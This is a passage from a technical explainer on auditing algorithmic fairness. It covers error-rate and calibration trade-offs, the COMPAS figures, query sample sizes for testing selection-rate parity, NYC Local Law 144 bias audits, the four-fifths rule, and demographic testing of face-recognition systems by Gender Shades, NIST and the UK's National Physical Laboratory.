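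They also simulated a lender that approves only people with at least about a 90% chance of paying their bills. Equalising the true positive rates brought both groups to 73%, up from 66% for less educated applicants and down from 80% for more educated ones. The lender's loss, a weighted count of its mistakes, rose from 0.517 to 0.532. Dropping sensitive inputs such as demographic details, a common alternative, raised the loss to 0.591 and left both groups with lower true positive rates. An auditor's checklist should therefore state whether each criterion applies to the scores or to the decisions.

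Base rates can also change in response to the rule. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who change their behaviour in response to how a classifier treats them, and proves that some rules then satisfy both error-rate balance and predictive parity. Chouldechova's identity implies that an imperfect rule can normally do this only if the groups' base rates end up equal. Equalising base rates only in the data may not remove a disparity. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026), who resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then suggested parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

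### Splitting a gap into forced and avoidable parts

An auditor who has outcomes can ask how much of an observed gap the base rates explain. Dividing Chouldechova's identity for one group by the same identity for the other gives the ratio of their false positive rates as a product of three factors:

ratio of false positive rates = ratio of p/(1 − p) × ratio of (1 − PPV)/PPV × ratio of true positive rates

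In ProPublica's counts for COMPAS, the false positive rate for Black defendants was about 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. This ratio is the product of three factors. The largest, about 1.63, comes from the difference in base rates. The higher true positive rate for Black defendants contributes a factor of about 1.38, which widens the gap, and their slightly higher PPV contributes about 0.85, which narrows it.

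If both groups had the midpoint of the observed values, a PPV of 61% and a true positive rate of 62%, the identity would give a gap of about 16 points, compared with the 21 observed. So about 16 points were unavoidable for a tool of this accuracy that met predictive parity and had equal true positive rates. The other 5 came from differences in PPV and true positive rate between the groups.

The 16-point figure depends on two assumptions, the tool's accuracy and predictive parity. If the PPV and true positive rate were both 80%, the unavoidable gap would be only 8 points, but an auditor cannot tell from the counts whether anyone could build such a tool from the information available. An auditor who preferred error-rate balance to predictive parity would treat the whole 21-point gap as avoidable and accept unequal PPVs instead. Gultchin and colleagues suggest comparing COMPAS with other models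 of similar accuracy and calibration to see whether any has more equal error rates. This comparison gives better evidence of an avoidable gap than the identity alone, but it requires records on which to train the other models.

A similar calculation exists for scores. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, assume only that the score is calibrated for the population as a whole. They prove that

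miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × [P(A = a | Y = 1) − P(A = a | Y = 0)]

Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the differences between the groups' outcome rates at each score, and imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences between their mean scores in each outcome class. The weights are larger where there are more people and where the groups are more evenly mixed. The expression in brackets measures how much more common group a is among positives than among negatives.

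For the lender in the first example, the mean squared error is 0.172. Group a makes up 60% of would-be repayers and 40% of would-be defaulters, so the right-hand side is 0.172 × 0.2 = 0.0344. The scores are calibrated within groups, so this total is all imbalance, with 0.12 × 0.127 among repayers and 0.12 × 0.16 among defaulters. Elzayn and Goldin call the total an "unfairness budget". A change that leaves accuracy the same can only move it between miscalibration and imbalance, while a more accurate score makes it smaller. The identity adds signed quantities, so disadvantages to opposite groups can cancel, and a small total does not prove that each part is small.

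### Which criterion should decide

The philosopher Brian Hedden made the best-known argument for calibration in 2021, and *People are not coins* (2022) describes it. Each person holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a predictor reports that number as the person's score. Hedden holds that nothing about this predictor is unfair. But if the people are split between two rooms whose coins have the same average label but different spreads, the predictor fails 10 of the 11 criteria Hedden considers and satisfies only calibration. Hedden concludes that none of those ten can be a requirement of fairness.

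Suppose half of the coins in one room have a label of 0.8 and half 0.2, while the coins in the other room are evenly split between 0.6 and 0.4. If the predictor flags every coin above 0.5, the expected false positive rate is 20% in the first room and 40% in the second. The base rate is 50% in both rooms, so under Chouldechova's identity, base rates explain none of this gap. Yet no predictor could have more information about the coins, so the part of a gap that base rates don't explain is not always a fault that a better model would correct.

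*People are not coins* replies that morally different types of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label describes only that coin, but a lender scores an applicant based on how other people behaved. The applicant may reasonably object to being judged by strangers' behavior, an objection that a coin's holder could not make.

Calibration also guarantees less than its defenders sometimes suggest. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) rejects their common claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" in every group, because real people belong to many groups at once. Suppose applicants who score 0.4 repay 40% of the time in both of the lender's groups, but within group a the younger half repay 20% of the time and the older half 60%. The score is calibrated by group, but it is twice the actual repayment rate of the younger applicants in group a.

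In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends the importance of error rates. She argues that calibration concerns what to believe about a person, while fairness usually concerns how to treat them. If the balance between false positives and false negatives differs across groups, that is a reason to suspect unfairness, but it doesn't by itself make the treatment unfair. Chouldechova shows how unequal error rates affect punishment when a flag leads directly to a penalty. If flagged defendants serve 12 months and others serve 2, the average sentences of Black and white defendants with no new arrest differ by 10 months multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With COMPAS's gap of 21 percentage points, the difference is about two months.

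Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel object in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within each group as well as on the decision rule. In the first lending example, applicants with the same score get the same decision and repay equally often, regardless of group. The error rates differ only because more of group a's applicants score 0.8. Suppose another 400 people from group a apply and all score 0.2, and 80 of them would repay. The lender refuses them all. Group a's false positive rate falls from 30% to 17% and its false negative rate rises from 20% to 29%. Both are now closer to group b's rates of 10% and 40%, so the lender looks fairer even though it treats everyone as it did before.

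Unequal error rates can result from differences in the groups' score distributions, which is a strong objection to treating them as proof of bias. But those distributions depend partly on what the lender chose to measure. A lender with poor data on one group could refuse far more of that group's good borrowers even though its scores stayed calibrated. An auditor would see this in the error rates but not by checking calibration.

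Unequal error rates are best treated as a reason to investigate, and calibration as a minimum standard for any score that someone will read as a probability. Which of them should decide a verdict depends on how the score is used. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) similarly argues that miscalibration between groups is unfair in some cases and not in others, so a persuasive example on either side does not generalise. These criteria all compare groups, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* also includes non-comparative complaints. A defendant whom a tool wrongly flags may have a grievance even if the tool makes this error equally often in both groups.

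### Why no finite checklist proves fairness

Testing a model against more criteria would not settle these disputes. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ at all, a model that satisfies any finite list of criteria will fail some other criterion. They call this the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all". Unlike the earlier theorems, it applies even when base rates are equal.

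In the theorem, a criterion is any function of a person's data whose average should be the same in both groups. Suppose 30% of group a earn $20,000, 40% earn $40,000 and 30% earn $60,000, while in group b the shares are 40%, 20% and 40%. Average income is $40,000 in both groups, so a checklist that compares only average income would show no difference. But a rule that approves everyone earning over $50,000 would select 30% of group a and 40% of group b.

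Adding that rule to the checklist would catch this difference, but with more income levels the groups could differ in another way that the longer list misses. A list of m criteria, together with the requirement that shares add up to 100%, gives m + 1 equations. With m + 2 income levels, people can always be shifted between levels in a way that satisfies all of them. Income can take any number of values, so no finite list is long enough. The general proof represents the difference between the groups' data as a vector and each criterion as a direction. A criterion holds when its direction is perpendicular to the difference. If every criterion on the list holds and the groups still differ, a new criterion in the direction of the difference itself fails.

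The theorem shows less about audits than its summary suggests, because the criterion that fails may have nothing to do with the model. For example, a lender that approved every applicant on identical terms would still violate some criterion because the two groups' incomes would differ. Matsui Smola and Smola accept that whether a difference matters depends on the application.

They also show that the result does not hold when the data take only a limited number of values, d, because d − 1 criteria are then enough. For a yes-or-no decision, an auditor can check demographic parity with one comparison of selection rates and error-rate balance with two comparisons of error rates. COMPAS's ten-point score has nine cut-offs, so nine comparisons show whether the groups have the same distribution of scores. With the right data, an auditor can therefore confirm that a model's decisions meet a named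 criterion. But the theorem does mean that passing a list of tests cannot justify a general certificate of fairness.

Even for the full data, a few criteria can cover most of the difference between groups. In the COMPAS records, the best two removed 90% of the squared difference between Black and white defendants' data. Removing 90% took 12 criteria for men and women in a census income dataset and 30 for white and non-white Californians. But these criteria are abstract functions calculated from the data, and an auditor would be unlikely to write them down in advance. The theorem does not cover individual or causal notions of fairness.

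## Testing equal selection rates from model outputs

Demographic parity is the group criterion closest to what an outside auditor can observe, because testing it doesn't require true outcomes. The auditor can get decisions by querying the model. Most of the difficulties come from the group labels and the sample from the reference population, which the auditor has to get elsewhere.

### The test and its sample size

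Suppose a nonprofit wants to test the lender from the first example, which approves 60% of applicants in group a and 30% in group b. The nonprofit first decides whom its conclusion should cover, say everyone who applied for a personal loan in one city last year. It then draws people at random from each group in that population, submits each person's profile to the model and compares the two approval rates. With n people per group and observed rates r_a and r_b, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the gap is

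(r_a − r_b) ± 1.96 · √[r_a(1 − r_a)/n + r_b(1 − r_b)/n]

If the nonprofit repeated the whole audit many times, about 95% of these intervals would contain the true gap. The margin after the ± sign is widest when both rates are near 50%. There, an auditor who wants a margin of m needs this many queries per group:

n = 0.5 · (1.96/m)²

| Margin on the gap | Queries per group | Total for two groups |
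|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | about 190 | about 380 |
| ±5 points | about 770 | about 1,540 |
| ±2 points | about 4,800 | about 9,600 |
| ±1 point | about 19,200 | about 38,400 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many queries, and auditors often work under a cap.

Refuting parity can take few queries. If the nonprofit queried only 50 people per group and saw rates of 60% and 30%, the interval for the gap would run from about 11 to 49 points, which is enough to refute parity at a five-point tolerance. Confirming parity takes far more queries because the whole interval has to fit inside the tolerance. Suppose another lender shows a gap of 3 points near a 50% selection rate. With 770 queries per group, the interval runs from −2 to 8 points, and the auditor can neither confirm nor refute parity. With 19,200 per group, it runs from 2 to 4 points, which confirms parity.

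The margin of error also depends on how the auditor divides the queries between groups. If group b makes up 10% of applicants and the auditor draws 1,540 people from the whole population, only about 154 will come from group b, and the margin grows from 5 points to about 8. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of dividing the queries. The most precise method sends more queries to the groups whose decisions vary more, but an auditor who knew that variation would already know the selection rates. The auditor can divide the queries equally without knowing it.

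De Vos and colleagues also studied auditors who test the same model, each for a different attribute, such as race or sex. Everyone has all of these attributes, so one auditor can reuse the answers another collected, and sharing them generally improved accuracy. Planning the queries together sometimes made accuracy worse as the number of attributes grew. A joint plan can divide the population by every combination of attributes (32 combinations for five yes-or-no attributes) and use as many queries on the rare combinations as on the common ones.

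### Choosing queries adaptively

An auditor who knows what kind of model the provider uses sometimes needs far fewer queries. For example, a lender might approve everyone whose income is above a secret cut-off somewhere between $0 and $200,000. The auditor first submits an income of $100,000. If the lender approves it, the cut-off is lower, so the auditor tries $50,000, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so 11 queries locate the cut-off to within $100. An auditor who knows the distribution of income in each group can then calculate both approval rates without more queries.

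*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) extends this idea to linear models, which approve a person when a weighted sum of d inputs exceeds a cut-off. The method runs one such search for each input, so the number of queries grows roughly in proportion to d. For random sampling, it grows with 1/ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept. The auditor can choose whichever method needs fewer queries, which is about min(d, 1/ε²), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Yan and Zhang prove that no method can do much better when the inputs in each group follow a normal distribution. For a model with 20 inputs and an accepted error of one percentage point, d is 20 and 1/ε² is 10,000, so searching could take far fewer queries than random sampling.

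The reduction in queries disappears for flexible families of models. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of profiles to which models in the family can assign every possible pattern of decisions. If the VC dimension is much larger than 1/ε², any query strategy needs on the order of 1/ε² queries to work for every population and every model in the family, so random sampling is close to optimal. This is a worst-case result, and a real model may be easier to audit, but an outsider usually can't tell whether it is.

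Adaptive auditing also requires the auditor to know the population, the groups and the family of models, which is more than a nonprofit is likely to know. The searches can require profiles with values far outside what a real applicant would enter, and a loan website may reject them. Yan and Zhang also consider estimates that would remain accurate if the provider later changed its model without changing its answers to the audit. These estimates can take many more queries.

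Some randomness matters even in a clever strategy. Suppose a model refuses everyone in group b, and the auditor uses a fixed procedure to query half of them. A different model could refuse those same people and approve the rest. The auditor would see identical answers from both models, although their selection rates for group b differ by 50 percentage points. With a modest number of random queries, the auditor would very likely be able to distinguish them.

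Auditors can also save queries by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear, but this requires a test designed for early stopping, such as the sequential tests that Pitsiorlas and colleagues study. An auditor who instead recalculates the interval above after every query and stops when it looks conclusive will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

### The same model on two populations

The gap in selection rates depends on who is in the sample. Suppose that in both groups, a model approves 10% of low-income people, 50% of middle-income people and 90% of high-income people. The table gives the share of each group in each income band, first among all adults in a city and then among the lender's applicants.

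| Income band | Approval rate | Adults, group a | Adults, group b | Applicants, group a | Applicants, group b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 32% |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| High | 90% | 40% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Overall approval rate | | 58% | 42% | 50% | 48.4% |

Among all adults the gap is 16 points, so the model fails a five-point tolerance. Among applicants the gap is 1.6 points, and the same model passes. An auditor who drew profiles from census data would measure how the model would treat the city's adults rather than how it treats the lender's applicants. More queries would not fix this, because they would only make the estimate for adults more precise. With 19,200 queries per group, the auditor would still report a gap of 16 points, with a margin of about 1.

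Ajarra and Basu (2026) make the same point formally in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* by defining the gap as a function of both the model and the population. A disparity among people who almost never apply adds almost nothing to the gap. An auditor with no information about the population can't say anything about demographic parity. If a model approves one kind of profile and refuses another, regardless of the person's group, it would approve all of group a and none of group b in a population where everyone in a has the first profile and everyone in b has the second. It would do the reverse if the groups swapped profiles.

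Invented profiles can mislead an auditor about selection rates. An auditor might write 1,000 realistic applications, label one copy of each as group a and another as group b, and compare the approval rates. If the model does not use group membership, the gap will be exactly zero, however much incomes differ between the real groups. This test checks whether the model reacts to the label, not whether it selects the real groups equally often.

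Applicants are not always the right population either. If a lender advertises only in wealthy neighbourhoods, the few members of group b who apply may be unusually well off, and the model may approve them as often as anyone else. An audit of applicants would miss a barrier that an audit of all adults would at least suggest. The right population depends on whether the auditor is studying the lender's decisions or access to credit in the city. For hiring in New York, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* reads the city's law as requiring employers to account for how their tools behave toward "the actual population of job seekers".

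An auditor who chose the wrong population can reuse the model's answers, which are still valid for the submitted profiles. If the lender later publishes its applicants' incomes, the auditor can reweight the answers and recalculate the gap in selection rates, as long as the applicants resemble the sampled people within each income band. The result will be less certain if the original sample contained few people of a kind that often applies.

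### When the auditor has to guess the group

Some datasets record people's self-reported race, but many lists of real people contain only names and addresses. American auditors then often estimate race from surname and neighbourhood, and errors in these estimates affect the measured gap in selection rates.

The simplest case is when mistakes have nothing to do with the model's decisions. Suppose that 85% of the people the auditor labels as group a really belong to it, and the same is true for group b. With true approval rates of 60% and 30%, the auditor will see

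labelled a: 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 30% = 55.5%

labelled b: 0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 60% = 34.5%

The observed gap is 21 points, although the true gap is 30. In general, if shares q_a and q_b of the two labels are correct, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by q_a + q_b − 1, which here is 0.7. An auditor who knows these shares can divide the observed gap by 0.7 to recover the true gap. The division also widens the margin of error by the same factor, so the same precision takes about twice as many queries. Without this correction, a true gap of 7 points will appear as 4.9 points and pass a five-point tolerance.

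Labelling errors that correlate with the decision are harder to correct, and they can make the gap look larger. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the auditor labels everyone in group a correctly but labels 200 members of group b as a because they live in wealthier neighbourhoods. If the lender approves 100 of those 200, and 200 of the 800 people still labelled b, the approval rate for label b is 25%. The 1,200 people labelled a have 700 approvals, or 58%. The apparent gap is 33 points, while the true gap is 30. To correct this, the auditor would need a sample with reliable group labels to learn whose labels are wrong and how often the model selects them. A larger sample labelled by the same method would reduce random error but leave this bias in place.

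### Gaps hidden in subgroups

A model can select equally by race and equally by sex and still treat some combinations very differently. Take 1,000 people in each of four subgroups:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| White applicants | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An auditor who compared Black with white applicants, and then men with women, would find no gap in either test, even though Black women are 20 percentage points less likely to be selected than Black men or white women.

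Checking four named subgroups is practical, but it involves comparing six pairs, which makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance. If a model selects exactly half of every subgroup and the auditor runs 770 queries in each, the largest observed gap will average about 3.7 percentage points. A standard correction raises the requirement to about 1,390 queries per subgroup to give at least 95% confidence in all six intervals at once, each with a margin of five points.

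Each additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of cells. Ten attributes divide people into 1,024 cells, and 770 queries for each would come to almost 800,000. The auditor might also want to test broader subgroups, such as older women regardless of race. If each attribute can be present, absent or ignored, there are more than 59,000 subgroups. The auditor has to limit what counts as a subgroup, because the set of everyone the model refused always has a selection rate of zero.

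Kearns, Neel, Roth and Wu (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, showed that finding a badly treated subgroup can be computationally hard even when the auditor has plenty of data and considers only simple subgroups. If a subgroup has an unusual selection rate, membership in it helps to predict the model's decisions, so searching for such a subgroup is equivalent to searching for a simple rule that predicts the decisions somewhat better than chance. Computer scientists have good reasons to think that no efficient method can always find such a rule when one exists. Ordinary learning algorithms often succeed in practice, so an auditor can use them to look for violations. If the auditor finds a subgroup with a large gap and fresh queries confirm it, this refutes parity for that subgroup. If the auditor finds nothing, a badly treated subgroup may still exist.

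Ajarra and Basu study the easier problem in which the auditor has already named k groups and wants to find the largest gap between any two. Random sampling needs on the order of k/ε² queries in total. In their method, ALeBi, each query contains one person from every group, and the provider returns only the differences between the decisions. With two groups, the answer is +1 if the model selects only the person from group a, −1 if it selects only the person from group b, and 0 if it treats them alike. For the lender in the first example, a randomly chosen pair gives +1 with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and −1 with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The average answer is 0.42 − 0.12 = 0.30, the gap in approval rates.

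ALeBi saves queries by starting with a set of possible patterns of differences and querying the model only about combinations of people on which the remaining patterns disagree. Ajarra and Basu tested it on models they had trained on COMPAS, German credit and student data. After 1,000 queries, its error was generally smaller than that of random sampling or of a method that reconstructs the model first, although reconstruction could be almost exact when the true model was on a finite list of candidate models. For a linear model on the COMPAS data, ALeBi's error was 0.002 percentage points, compared with 0.005 for Yan and Zhang's method. A poor choice of population can introduce far larger errors than either of these.

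The method also reveals less about individual decisions, which may make providers more willing to take part. But it needs a provider that will answer in this form, a pool of people whose groups are known, and a suitable family of candidates. It also does not search for subgroups the auditor has not named.

### Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a version of this test in yearly bias audits of hiring tools, which an independent auditor must carry out. The requirement took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

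The audit compares selection rates using ratios instead of differences. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each category's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any category. In the table of four subgroups above, the impact ratio for Black women is 40/60, or 0.67. The city's rules would reveal this gap because they require ratios for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity, as well as for each separately. However, the auditor may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data. Ratios for very small categories are unreliable, but leaving them out can hide a real disparity.

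Many tools give candidates a score and leave the decision to the employer. For these, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. This can be misleading if the employer's real cut-off is much higher. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and these are 150 men and 50 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

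These audits usually avoid the problem of an unknown population because they use records of real candidates. But an employer that has never used a tool may rely on an audit based on other employers' candidates, who may differ from its own. The audits also measure only one kind of bias, so *Null Compliance* calls them "disparate impact" audits. Disparate impact is the legal term for a practice that disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to.

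The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The law's main effect is to inform the public, which works only if employers publish the audits. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to candidates from 13. Nearly all the audits it found had impact ratios above 0.8. This is weak evidence that hiring tools in general have ratios that high, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool, and those with poor results have a reason to decide that it does not. Because of this discretion, a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law.

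In a wider search, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every public audit they could find by early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, had audits they could find.

The New York State Comptroller then reviewed the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" in the review, published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team looked at the same companies and found 17 cases. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144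 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, write that the failings included inadequate reviews of the bias audits, inconsistent handling of complaints and little proactive enforcement. The agency agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

The law remains in force, and enforcement may become stricter. In its November alert *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the agency to be more aggressive in general under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission. It's too early to say whether this will lead more employers to publish audits.

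### The four-fifths rule

People often compare impact ratios with the four-fifths rule, although Local Law 144 does not adopt it. The rule sets a minimum ratio of 0.8 and comes from federal hiring guidelines issued in 1978. When the higher selection rate is 25%, the rule is equivalent to limiting the difference between the two rates to five percentage points. If the higher rate is above 25%, a model can satisfy the rule with a gap of more than five points, and if it is below 25%, a model can fail with a gap of less than five.

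The rule's main statistical weakness is that it ignores sample size. If an employer hires five of ten applicants from one group and three of ten from the other, the ratio is 0.6, but one more hire from the second group would raise it to 0.8. A large employer might select 50% of applicants from one group and 42% from another, with 10,000 applicants in each. Its ratio of 0.84 satisfies the rule, even though the 8-point gap has a margin of error of only 1.4 points. Low selection rates make the problem worse. If an auditor makes 770 queries per group and finds rates of 5% and 4%, the ratio is 0.8, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.3.

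The verdict can also depend on whether the auditor counts selections or rejections. If an employer's first screen passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio of selection rates is 0.92. But the employer rejects members of the second group five times as often.

Defenders can answer much of this by pointing out that the rule was meant as a first screen. Under the 1978 guidelines, smaller differences can count as adverse impact when they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not count when they are based on small numbers. An auditor can follow the same approach by reporting the selection rates, their ratio and a confidence interval together.

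A more basic objection is that unequal selection rates do not show that a tool is unfair. Applicants may differ in skills that the job requires, and the ratio does not measure how well anyone would perform. Federal agencies now go further. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the Federal Trade Commission said in August 2026 that it would stop bringing disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that in October the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on hiring. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

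Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, defends the law behind the rule in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the question for any screening method under the Civil Rights Act is whether it measures what the job requires. On this view, an employer with a low ratio does not have to equalise selection rates if it can show that its test is relevant to the job. This is a good answer to the claim that the law demands equal results, but it is less convincing about incentives, since an employer may find it cheaper to adjust its selection rates than to prove in court that its test is valid. The argument also reveals a limit of selection-rate audits, because an outsider who has only the model's outputs cannot show whether the tool predicts good work.

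## Testing error rates and calibration when true outcomes are known

An outside auditor can check a model's predictions if they can obtain the right answer, Y, before sending each query. An auditor who takes two photographs of the same woman knows that a face-matching system should match them. For a speech recognizer, a speaker who reads from a script supplies the correct transcript. For a model that flags toxic comments, human raters can label each comment. The raters may disagree, and the audit then measures the model's agreement with them.

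Loans and bail decisions are different, because repayment and rearrest lie in the future when the model gives its score.

### The error-rate test

The auditor sorts the labelled cases into four cells, the positives and negatives in each group, and submits them to the model. The positives give each group's false negative rate, and the negatives give its false positive rate. The auditor compares these rates between groups in the same way as selection rates, so the same sample sizes apply to each cell. A margin of five points requires at most about 770 cases per cell, or 1,540 queries for equal opportunity and 3,080 for error-rate balance. A gap above the tolerance in either error rate refutes error-rate balance.

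The labels can cost more than the queries. If 10% of comments are toxic, raters have to read about 7,700 comments from each group to find 770 toxic ones.

### Gender Shades

In 2017, the best-known audit of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classified faces as male or female. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person a skin type on a six-point scale, and annotators labelled gender from names, titles and appearance. The table shows the share of each group that each system misclassified.

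| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The paper describes these error rates as one minus the positive predictive value, but they are consistent with the group sizes only if they measure the share of people actually in each group who were misclassified. For example, Microsoft's system misclassified about 56 of roughly 270 darker-skinned women. About 92% of the darker-skinned people it labelled female were women, which is a positive predictive value, but the paper lists it as a true positive rate.

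With 270 women, the margin of error on Microsoft's 20.8% error rate is about five points, so the test easily rules out equal error rates. To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits separately. These were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included people of both lighter and darker skin. Among the South African portraits, Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else.

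### Government tests of face recognition

Current government tests concern face recognition, which compares photographs to establish identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the largest programme. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST tests them as black boxes on photographs the developers have not seen.

In its one-to-one test, NIST measures how often an algorithm wrongly matches two different people. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, both people in each pair have the same sex, age group and region of birth. Random pairs would include many people who look nothing alike, which would make the error rate misleadingly low. NIST sets one threshold for each algorithm, at which the overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000.

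The rates for particular groups can be far from that average. Grother (2026) reports in *Face Recognition* that one algorithm from 2023 wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. If a system compared a stranger with 100 people from the stranger's own group, and each comparison were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be about 0.6% for the Polish men and 75% for the Nigerian women.

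Measuring such low rates requires many comparisons. An auditor who finds no false matches in 1,000 comparisons can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

NIST also tests searches of a whole database. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, describes a database of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 people, which NIST searches with 858,098 photographs from visa-style applications. It compares eight groups, defined by sex and four regions of birth, with country of birth standing in for ethnicity. In one highlighted result, the false positive rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

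Part of such a gap comes from the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. An East Asian woman therefore has more chances to match someone who resembles her. NIST warns that its false positive rates do not apply to other databases, so an auditor cannot use them to predict the results of a particular police force's searches.

NIST attributes many false negatives to poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people, whereas false positives occur even with excellent pictures. An auditor whose photographs are worse for one group could therefore find a gap in false negatives that better photography would remove.

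The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the algorithm that police use to search the Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The laboratory used 401 volunteers and a reference database of about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally by sex and among Asian, Black and White people. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

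| Similarity threshold | Measure | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | False positive rate | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | True positive rate | 91% | 98% | 87% |

At the lower threshold, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The higher threshold, 0.9, eliminated false positives, but the groups still differed in how often the algorithm found the right person. An auditor who checked only false positives at the higher threshold would have missed that difference.

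The number of searches makes the sample look larger than it is. The test included 60 Black women, and each volunteer supplied about ten photographs for the searches that should have found nobody. Ten photographs of one woman are weaker evidence about Black women in general than photographs of ten women.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office responded that it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. This claim is weaker than showing that the groups' error rates are close, because a small test can miss a large difference.

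In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), only three volunteers, an Asian man, a Black man and a Black woman, triggered false alerts at a threshold of 55 with a watchlist of about 180,000 face images. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups and judged the system equitable at that threshold for watchlists of up to 18,000. At a threshold of 50, which gave it more false alerts to analyse, it found a significant difference and judged the system not equitable.

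The test produced no false alerts among 168 White volunteers and two among 111 Black volunteers. Taken separately, these results are compatible with true shares as high as 1.8% and 5.6%. With a watchlist a tenth of the size, both shares would be well under 1%, so the absolute gap is probably small. But the test cannot rule out that false alerts affect Black people many times as often as White people.

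### Equal opportunity under a query limit

Pitsiorlas and colleagues measured how many queries an auditor needs when every true outcome is available. They trained models on two census-type datasets, the older Adult dataset and 2018 survey data from California. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the protected attribute was sex. The tolerance was five percentage points, and the auditor could send at most 4,000 queries. The researchers repeated each audit 20 times, shuffling the cases each time.

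After each answer, their test calculates

Λ = log [best fit with a gap above 0.05 / best fit with a gap of at most 0.05]

Here "fit" means the probability of the observed decisions under a given pair of selection rates, or a given pair of true positive rates when the test is for equal opportunity. The test reports a violation when Λ reaches 2.77, meaning the first explanation fits 16 times as well as the second. It reports compliance when Λ falls to −1.56, meaning the second fits about 4.75 times as well as the first. Otherwise it continues until the queries or the cases run out. These limits come from a classical test with nominal error rates of 5% and 20%, but they do not guarantee those rates here.

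Suppose the model selects 60% of men and 40% of women. If the sample matches those rates, the test reports a violation after about 120 queries per group. If the model instead selects 50% of both, the test needs about 620 queries per group to report compliance.

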